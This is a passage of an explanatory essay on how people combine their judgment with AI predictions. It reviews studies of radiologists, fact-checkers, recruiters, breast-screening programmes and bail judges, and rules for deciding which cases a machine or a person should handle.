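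Double counting should matter wherever people and machines share evidence. If the bakery owner had missed payments, they would be in the file and already reflected in the score, so an officer who marked her down for both the payments and the score would be counting them twice. The school contract is not in the score, so the officer should count it in full. In the model of Amin and colleagues, even people who double-count benefit from advice if the overlap in evidence is small. With a moderate overlap, a weak machine makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With a large overlap, the best choice is always either the person alone or the machine alone.

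### Too much weight and too little effort

Automation bias can do harm even without any overlap. If the radiologist at 25% gets new evidence that should take her to 40% but gives it three times its proper weight, she ends up at 73%. With a cut-off of 50%, she then acts when she shouldn't.

The average radiologist underweighted the AI, but individuals differ a lot. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI that flags pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Some rejected half of its positive findings, and others accepted nearly all of them. The same people can also both reject good advice and accept bad advice. In the question-answering experiment from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and dropped a correct answer of their own for a wrong AI answer 1.7%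 of the time. The second figure rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on the wrong answer. Two AIs may share the same mistake, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it appears.

A different worry is that good advice makes people stop working. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that tested mathematical ability, so he knew which candidates were good enough. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told them which they had. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

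Recruiters did better with any of the three AIs than without one. But those with the weaker (75%) AI spent more time on each application than those with the stronger (85%) AI, and did slightly better. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The difference in performance between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a 10-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

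Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which people choose whether to make an effort. They would rather avoid effort, but it always produces the right answer, so they work when the machine leaves them unsure and copy its answer when it seems nearly certain. People copy a better machine more often, which can produce more errors overall. The explanation depends heavily on the assumption that effort always succeeds, which doesn't fit recruiters who were right only 72% of the time unaided.

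Collins points out that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have scored 85% if they had always copied it. They scored about 74%, so they must have wrongly reversed at least 10 correct recommendations in every 100. The experiment gives decent evidence that people spend less time when they believe the machine is better, but their low scores came from overriding it too much, which looks more like automation neglect. Collins also doubts that the difference between the AIs would replicate, because it was only just significant and the descriptions recruiters read differed in wording ("very well" against "well") as well as in the percentages. The experiment doesn't test whether attention fades over a long watch, because the recruiters worked for about an hour and made every decision themselves.

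### Do people distrust algorithms?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) suggests that automation neglect arises partly because people lose confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes. Participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

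Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people making estimates moved further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The effect was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

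The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. People showed aversion after seeing the algorithm err, while appreciation appeared mostly among people who hadn't. The comparisons also differed, and someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but still trust their own judgment more than either. Neither experiment shows whether people give an algorithm the right weight, because a person can move further towards an algorithm's advice than towards a stranger's and still not move far enough.

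Experts can also neglect a machine's advice without distrusting it. In the radiology experiment's closing survey, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Yet as a group they gave it about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Most of them seem to have thought well of the AI but not known how to use a number like 33%.

### What has been tried

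Agarwal and colleagues offered a random subset of the radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus that depended on their accuracy, but this did not significantly change the AI's effects. We would expect this if the problem is how people reason rather than how hard they try. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, so they were probably already trying.

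There is less evidence about training. All the radiologists read about how the AI worked and how accurate it was, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test. Because they all got this training, the experiment can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't prevent the errors.

To benefit from a machine's advice, people may need to learn about their own ability as well as about the machine. In *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2026), Andrew Caplin and colleagues had participants judge from photographs whether people were over 21. The study had 732 participants, according to INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?*. Those who were worse at the task gained more from the AI, and among people of equal ability, those with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more.

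Martin (2026), who is also an author of the original experiment, found the same pattern in the data on the 227 radiologists in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. Across 15 findings, average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, a gain small enough to be consistent with the disappointing main result. Holding accuracy fixed, radiologists whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their actual accuracy gained about half a percentage point more. These are associations, and the one for confidence loses significance in several of the smaller samples. Neither study taught anyone to judge their own ability better, so we don't know whether that would help.

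Experience does change how experts respond to a machine's advice. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's hospital data, which cover over 100,000 scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped questioning its findings. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but mortality would be a crude way to detect either change. The monthly number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, so the AI may have been useful even if diagnoses were no better.

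Redesigning the advice has so far produced similarly ambiguous results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, an explanation, or both. People followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice in 61.8% of cases with the plain version and 66.9% with both additions. But the additions did not make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They did better because they followed the AI more often, and it was usually right. Across all versions, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Together, these figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have done better than the average participant with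 even the best design.

Explanations can also draw attention to the wrong things. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the best signs that an AI's answer was correct were coherent reasoning and an explanation that showed an understanding of the question. People relied more on surface features such as quotations, much like the physicians who accepted wrong answers when a cited text seemed to support them.

Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the radiology study, proposes two other remedies in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025). One is to train people to combine probabilities. The other is to train the AI on information that the person isn't already using, so that the two opinions overlap less and treating them as separate does less harm. An AI trained this way might be less accurate alone but more useful as an adviser. Neither remedy has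 been tested yet, and the right one may depend on the job, since fact-checkers in another of his experiments mainly overrated their own information. Telling people about the overlap is unlikely to be enough, because the radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray and still counted the X-ray twice.

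## Which cases should the machine decide, and which should go to a person?

Training people to use a machine's predictions properly may be slow or may not work. An organisation can instead use selective automation, which means choosing which cases the machine decides and which go to a person. The hard part is deciding where to put the cut-offs.

### A rule for splitting the cases

Two of the economists behind the radiology experiment have worked out a rule with a third colleague. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. Let x be the machine's calibrated probability that the answer is yes. A machine that decides alone says yes when x is above one half, so it is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who has seen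 x gets the answer right. The machine should then decide alone whenever

max{x, 1 − x} > V(x)

and a person should decide otherwise. These are the values from their fact-checking experiment at four points on the scale:

| Machine's probability that the statement is true (x) | Machine alone is right | Person who sees x is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Machine |
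| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Machine |

At x = 0.5, the machine is no more accurate than a coin toss, and a person who can look things up does 12 points better. At x = 0.81, the person does slightly worse than the machine, despite seeing its prediction on the screen.

The rule is convenient because the designer doesn't need to know why people make mistakes. Distrust, double counting and laziness all lower V(x), which the designer can measure by showing people predictions and recording how often they are right at each value of x. Someone who used the predictions perfectly would be right with probability at least max{x, 1 − x}, since she could always copy the machine. So the rule takes a case away from people only because they are using the prediction badly.

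It assumes that people's accuracy depends on the number they see and not on how that number is worded or which cases the machine has already decided itself. It also counts both kinds of error equally, which a bank wouldn't, but V can measure profit instead of accuracy. In the loan example, where a repaid loan earns £500 and a default costs £9,500, the machine approves applicants whose default probability p is below 5%. A perfect officer could stop the loans in this group that would default, which is worth £9,500 × p per applicant. Above 5%, where the machine refuses everyone, she could approve the applicants who would repay, which is worth £500 × (1 − p).

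| Default probability | Most that a perfect officer could add per applicant |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | £47.50 |
| 2% | £190 |
| 5% | £475 |
| 8% | £460 |
| 20% | £400 |
| 50% | £250 |

The most valuable cases to refer are therefore those near the cut-off, not those near 50%. Referring the bakery owner, at 8%, is worth close to the maximum. Real officers add much less than these figures, and since a wrong approval costs 19 times as much as a wrong refusal, they could easily lose money on applicants well above the cut-off. But even as upper limits, the figures rule out referring an applicant at 0.5% if an officer's review costs more than £47.50.

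### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, about two thirds of which were true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

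Participants got 73.5% of the statements right overall, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have got alone. But they did clearly better than the AI when its probability was near the middle and clearly worse when it was near either end. Participants and the AI were equally accurate at probabilities of 0.33 and 0.69, so the best policy is to automate decisions outside that range and refer the statements inside it, a little under half of the total, to a person.

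People did badly at the ends of the scale mostly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. According to Agarwal and colleagues, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds, but this seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly.

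The second stage tested the rule's forecasts with another 2,000 people, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. One policy, the "stoplight", replaced the exact probability with one of three values, in effect telling people "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true".

| Who decides | What people see | Forecast accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
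| AI outside 0.33–0.69, people inside | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI outside 0.40–0.67, people inside | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three values | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

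The times are averages over all statements, including those on which people spent no time because the AI decided.

The best split between the AI and people was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who decided every case with the AI's help. These gains are small, but the saving in time is much bigger, since the split used less than half as much human work as having people decide every case.

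Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people decided every case, seeing the AI's predictions added about 3.5 points. The gain was larger because the useful predictions are the confident ones, which nobody needs to see when the AI decides those cases itself. Under the split, the AI and the people both contributed, but on different statements. The best possible formula for combining each person's stated probability with the AI's reached only 75.3%, so a better way of merging the two would have added little.

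The forecasts came within 1.6 points of the results for all five policies, which is good support for the method. The largest miss was for people who had no help from the AI. They did better than forecast, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

A designer who wants people to keep deciding would probably get slightly better results by showing them the AI's true probabilities than by exaggerating them, for example by displaying 100% whenever the probability is above 75%. If people took the exaggerated numbers at face value, accuracy would reach 74.7%, nearly as good as the split. But they would probably learn what "100%" really meant, and accuracy would then be 73.3% by the paper's calculation, slightly lower than with the true numbers.

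The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 are no guide to what a hospital or a bank should use, because the participants were amateurs who took less than a minute over each statement, and the radiologists in the earlier experiment did not share their overconfidence. The method applies more widely, because anyone who can check answers against the truth can measure V(x) for their own staff. A bank could do this for refused applicants only by lending to some of them as an experiment.

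### What happens as the machine improves

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024 but is well behind now. The August 2026 revision replaces its predictions with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. The revision adds no new participants, and its calculation keeps the V(x) from 2024 and changes only how often each value of x occurs.

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
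|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having people decide every statement was slightly more accurate than full automation with GPT-4o, but with the newer model, Sol, it would be more than 3 points less accurate. The best split with Sol still sends people about one statement in seven, but this improves on full automation by only about 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. Most of the statements sent to people now lie near the edges of the range, where a person is barely better than the machine. People have to check about 35 statements for each extra correct answer with Sol, up from about 20 with GPT-4o, so paying them is harder to justify.

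Even 0.4 points may be too high an estimate. People scored 62% at x = 0.5 on statements that a model without internet access couldn't settle, and they could often settle these by searching. If a model has already searched and is still unsure, the statement is probably hard to look up, and people may do worse on it. The researchers also checked 20 of the statements that Sol was marked wrong on and found that 12 had an incorrect or ambiguous label in the answer key. The sample is small, but it suggests that Sol's real accuracy is well above 86.4% and that a difference of 0.4 points is smaller than the noise in the labels.

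Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, everyone starts with some shared background knowledge, and the person and the machine each add information. The model measures information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Call the three precisions τ<sub>0</sub>, τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub>, for the background, the human and the AI, and let λ be the share of the machine's information that the person already has. The person double-counts this shared part, as the radiologists did. The expected squared error is then

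machine alone: 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>)

person with the machine: 1/T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/T², where T = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>

The second formula starts with the error that a person would make if the two sources really were separate, and adds a penalty for the overlap. Comparing the two, the machine alone beats the assisted person when

2λτ<sub>A</sub>(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>) > τ<sub>H</sub>(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>)

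If the person's information is as precise as the background knowledge, the threshold works out as follows:

| Share of the machine's information that the person already has | The machine alone is best once its information is this many times as precise as the person's |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 |
| 25% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 75% or more | 1.0 |

With no overlap, the left side is zero and the assisted person always does better. This threshold applies to a whole task, whereas V(x) sorts the cases within one, and the two are based on different mistakes. The fact-checkers' information overlapped little with the AI's, and their problem was overconfidence. Both methods lead to the same conclusion, which is somewhat reassuring.

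Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if machines keep improving and people don't learn to use them better. I think that depends on how much information the machine can get. In their model, the machine draws on a limited pool of accessible information and may exhaust it before reaching the threshold. Suppose the loan officer already has a quarter of the machine's information. If the bank's data is only twice as precise as her information, the machine never reaches the threshold of 2.6, and the officer is still worth having. Facts like the school contract would keep her useful as long as they stay out of the data.

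Chess is the usual example of a task in which people once added value to a human-computer team but later stopped doing so. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, played a match the next year in which both players could consult a computer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he describes a 2005 online tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at working with the machines.

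Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person. Players in top-level correspondence chess, who have days for each move and may use programs, now draw nearly all their games. This is only weak evidence that the person adds almost nothing, because chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough, and then even a person who improved on the program's play would still draw. The 2005 result was true of the programs of 2005, but people went on quoting it for years as though it were a general fact about humans and machines.

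### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The best evidence from real decisions comes from breast screening. In many programmes two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although the great majority show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

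The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading work by 44%. If the reading rule gives roughly nine scans in ten one reader and the rest two, the average falls from 2 readings per scan to 1.1, a saving of about 45%.

Finding more cancers is not automatically good, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Many of these are cancers that the screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported this result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's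 *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That is about 82 women compared with 93.

The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. It did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% fall in these cancers was not statistically significant.

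Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity by itself, because sensitivity is calculated here as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. So about two thirds of the improvement is a real gain only if the extra cancers needed to be found. Most probably did, since the panel says that most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

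A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial isn't evidence that AI can read mammograms alone, though it is sometimes taken that way. The AI decided how much human attention each scan received. It also marked suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the benefit of the marking from the benefit of the sorting. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, is closer to a test of full automation. In it, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), according to the same ten-year review. If other studies find the same, the comparison that matters will be between one radiologist with AI and AI alone, which MASAI didn't test.

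Germany's PRAIM study was larger and closer to routine practice, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the study, which took place within the national programme, where two radiologists read each scan independently. The AI labelled some scans as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist was about to clear a scan it rated highly suspicious. The alert reverses the usual roles, because the machine reviews the person's decision.

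The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, among 463,094 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 compared with 38.3 per 1,000), and 17.9% of those recalled had cancer, compared with 14.9% without AI. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so some of the difference could reflect which radiologists used it and on which scans. The results are in the same direction as those from MASAI and from Denmark, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the programme introduced AI, while the reading work fell by a third. I would give MASAI the most weight and treat the other two as evidence that its results are not unique to one trial.

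### Splitting the work within a case

Organisations can also divide the work on a single case, and a few studies suggest that this is worth more attention than it gets.

One way is to let the machine do most of an assessment and ask a person about selected parts. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tried this on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness, and had a language model assess all of them. Their method then selected aspects for a person to judge, giving priority to those that matter most to the final score and on which the model's assessment leaves the most doubt. With 20% to 30% of the human input, it predicted the final review scores about as well as a full human review did. Those scores came from human reviewers, however, so the study shows that the method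 can reproduce their verdicts with less human input, but it doesn't test whether the verdicts were right. A lender could similarly ask the loan officer only whether the bakery has new customers and leave the accounts to the software.

The machine can also narrow the options and leave the choice to the person. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. At each step the AI scored the possible moves, and the player could choose only among those that scored close to the best. When one move scored far above the rest, the player had to take it. A single setting controls how close to the best a move must score, and the researchers found the best value for it by experiment.

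Players with this help scored about 30% higher than players without it and over 2% higher than the AI alone. The 2% gain is more interesting because the AI was much better than unaided players, and in that situation combinations usually do worse than the machine alone. The design may have worked because players could not override the AI where it was confident, so they could not make the mistake the fact-checkers made. This evidence comes from a game and would be more convincing with professionals and real stakes.

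A third possibility is to divide the work by stage. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a recruitment firm and about 70,000 job applicants. The firm randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

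Applicants in the AI group received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start a job, and were 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. All three figures are based on everyone who applied. Since the last two rose by almost the same amount, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for a month as the others hired. The firm filled more places, but the experiment doesn't show that it chose better workers. The AI interviews also produced more information relevant to hiring, which would explain why recruiters found more people they were willing to take. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

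Every group had a human decision-maker, though, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the recruiters made better decisions than a machine would have.

### What the split depends on

Any rule that sorts cases by the machine's confidence needs that confidence to match its accuracy. If only 57% of the statements that a machine scores at 90% are true, the rule will leave them to the machine, which will get 57% right, when people could have got 64%. The scores can be corrected where the truth is available. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

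The correction lasts only while new cases resemble the old ones. Regular recalibration can keep up with slow changes, but sudden ones are harder to handle, particularly when outcomes take a long time to appear. If a recession doubles defaults among small bakeries, the bank's software will keep approving applicants it rates at a 2% risk of default until enough of them have stopped paying. No officer will look at those files, because 2% is in the range the software decides alone. A sensible precaution is to also send people a small random sample of the cases the software is confident about. This lowers accuracy slightly if people are worse at such cases, but the bank can avoid that by recording the officer's view without acting on it.

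The machine's errors must also tend to fall where it is unsure, because people never see the cases it decides confidently. This gets harder to check as machines improve. In the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best split leaves about 13 errors in every 100 statements. If people get roughly two thirds of the 14 statements referred to them right, they make between 4 and 5 of those errors, and the other 8 or 9 are in statements that Sol decided confidently. Some of these will be faults in the answer key, but the proportion is still a concern for anyone relying on the referral rule as a safeguard.

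Breast screening has the same weakness. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the AI system from MASAI on past Norwegian mammograms. The version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the scans that preceded an interval cancer would have gone to a single reader. Some of those cancers were probably not yet visible, so no rule could have picked them out. But a newer version of the system improved only on the cancers that radiologists already find, giving its top score to 93.5% of them and to 44.5% of the interval cancers.

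## Do overrides by judges, managers and caseworkers improve decisions?

The radiologists and fact-checkers in the earlier experiments worked on questions with known answers. Judges, recruiters and loan officers find out whether they were right months later, if ever. But they often have contextual information, like the bakery owner's school contract, that most of those experiments left out. Field studies can therefore test whether people make good use of information the machine lacks.

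### The outcomes nobody sees

A judge who jails a defendant until trial never finds out whether he would have come back to court, just as a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The outcome (the "label") exists only when the decision went one way, and whoever made the decision may have had good reasons for it.

Suppose a risk score rates 100 defendants as equally risky. A judge releases 80 of them, and 12 of those 80 miss a court date or commit a new offence. Would a machine that released all 100 have done well? Let r be the share the judge releases, m<sub>R</sub> the misconduct rate among them, and m<sub>D</sub> the rate there would have been among the people she jailed. The rate for the whole group is

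m = r·m<sub>R</sub> + (1 − r)·m<sub>D</sub>

Here r is 80% and m<sub>R</sub> is 15%, but nobody knows m<sub>D</sub>. If the judge jailed people at random, m<sub>D</sub> is also 15%. If she jailed those who had threatened a witness, which the score ignores, m<sub>D</sub> might be 50%, which would make m 22%. An analyst who assumed 15% for everybody would then overlook the judge's good decisions and overrate the machine. From the data alone, we can conclude only that m is between 12% and 32%.

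Such ranges are usually too wide to be useful. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override a risk score. This kind of calculation showed only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the score. Every study of overrides must either estimate m<sub>D</sub> or do without it, and the strength of its evidence depends heavily on how well that works.

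### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known comparison of judges with a machine, used data on about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train and test a model that predicts misconduct before trial. In its simulations, letting the model choose whom to jail could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, the risk New York judges have to predict, as *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

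Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by using the fact that cases reach lenient and strict judges more or less at random. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, so they knew how all of them had behaved. They then had the model jail the riskiest of these defendants until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would. The model would have prevented more crime than the stricter judges did for the same number of extra people in jail. The headline simulations also release some people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on an estimate of how those people would have behaved.

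This is strong evidence that a model can rank defendants better than judges can. But the judges never saw the model's predictions, so the study compares judges alone with the model alone and doesn't test whether overrides help.

In later work on the same courts, Ashesh Rambachan makes a weaker claim with fewer assumptions. He tested whether judges' choices could be reasonable given some set of priorities and some private knowledge about defendants. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The other judges may also make mistakes that his test can't detect.

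### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova and colleagues test overrides using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained details that the scores ignore, such as a full description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all cases.

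A judge might override the score only because she is stricter than the people who designed it. The researchers therefore compared each judge's decisions with a rule for releasing the same share of defendants based on their scores. If she releases 85%, the rule is to release the 85% with the lowest scores.

The researchers estimated the missing outcomes using the near-random assignment of cases to judges within each shift. Among defendants below a given score, some judges release almost everyone and others release noticeably fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's rate of defendant misconduct against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to a 100% release rate to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released.

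On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate among released defendants 2.4 percentage points higher than following the score would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and this estimate held up in a version of the analysis that relied much less on extrapolation, which still gave at least 87%. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

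The paper's totals allow a rough check on whether the defendants whom judges jailed were riskier than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again, which is 13.2 of every 100 defendants. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 of every 100 would have done so. Releasing the other 17 would therefore have added only about 1.5 cases of misconduct, a rate of 9%, which is lower than the 15.9% among those released. The 14.7 estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the rate among the jailed could have been as high as about 20%. The jailed defendants may have been somewhat riskier than the others, but probably not by much.

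About 10% of the judges did better than the score. Luck doesn't seem to explain this, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise). The judges who did better than the score and those who didn't overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data the score uses.

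The better judges seem to have made better use of the other information. In a survey about how they set money bail, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though that case provided almost no information about the next defendant.

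A court that wanted to let only the good judges override the score would have trouble identifying them. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases in nearly three and a half years, and about 500 of those defendants were released. With 500 defendants, chance alone can move the misconduct rate among those a judge releases by about 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the score. The researchers say that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on.

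A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge received a risk assessment in a random subset of cases and decided the rest without one. Seeing the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail significantly more accurate. But automatically following its recommendations would have been worse than letting the judge decide, with or without the assessment, because it would have required cash bail more often from people who would have caused no trouble.

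Randomising who sees the assessment allows a fair comparison between assisted and unassisted decisions. But the researchers couldn't observe how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it, so they could only estimate a range for how well the machine would perform alone.

The two studies also test different things. Angelova and colleagues set the score's release rate equal to the judge's, which tests how well the score ranks defendants. The Wisconsin trial tests the recommendations as they stand, including the designers' choice of cut-off. If a score ranks people well but its cut-off is too strict, a judge who ignores some of the harsh recommendations will make better decisions than the recommendations alone would. The court could also move the cut-off.

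### Recruiters and underwriters

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms struggled to keep staff, with the median worker leaving after 99 days. They introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and recruiters could follow the rating or not. After that, 445 recruiters made about 91,000 hires.

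Introducing the test at a site made new hires stay about 25% longer, so the test provided useful information. The researchers then counted how often each recruiter made exceptions to it. Suppose three green applicants and two yellow ones apply for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. Passing over two greens for a yellow counts as two exceptions. She could have made at most six, by hiring both yellows over all three greens, so her exception rate is 33%. The average across the firms was 22%.

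Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter, even among recruiters at the same site with similar applicants. The test also helped less at sites that made more exceptions. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a site with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a site one standard deviation above average.

Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, but some applicants whom the test rated green lost out to a yellow and were hired at the same firm in a later month. They stayed about 4% longer than the yellows who had beaten them, although that estimate is noisy. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed about 14% longer than the reds. If the recruiters had made these exceptions because they saw something the test missed, the yellows and reds should have stayed longer than the greens they beat.

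The main weakness is that the researchers had data on hires but not on job offers. A recruiter who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had turned her down looks as if she had made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely. The study also compares recruiters who made many exceptions with those who made fewer, so it doesn't establish whether a firm would do better by banning exceptions altogether.

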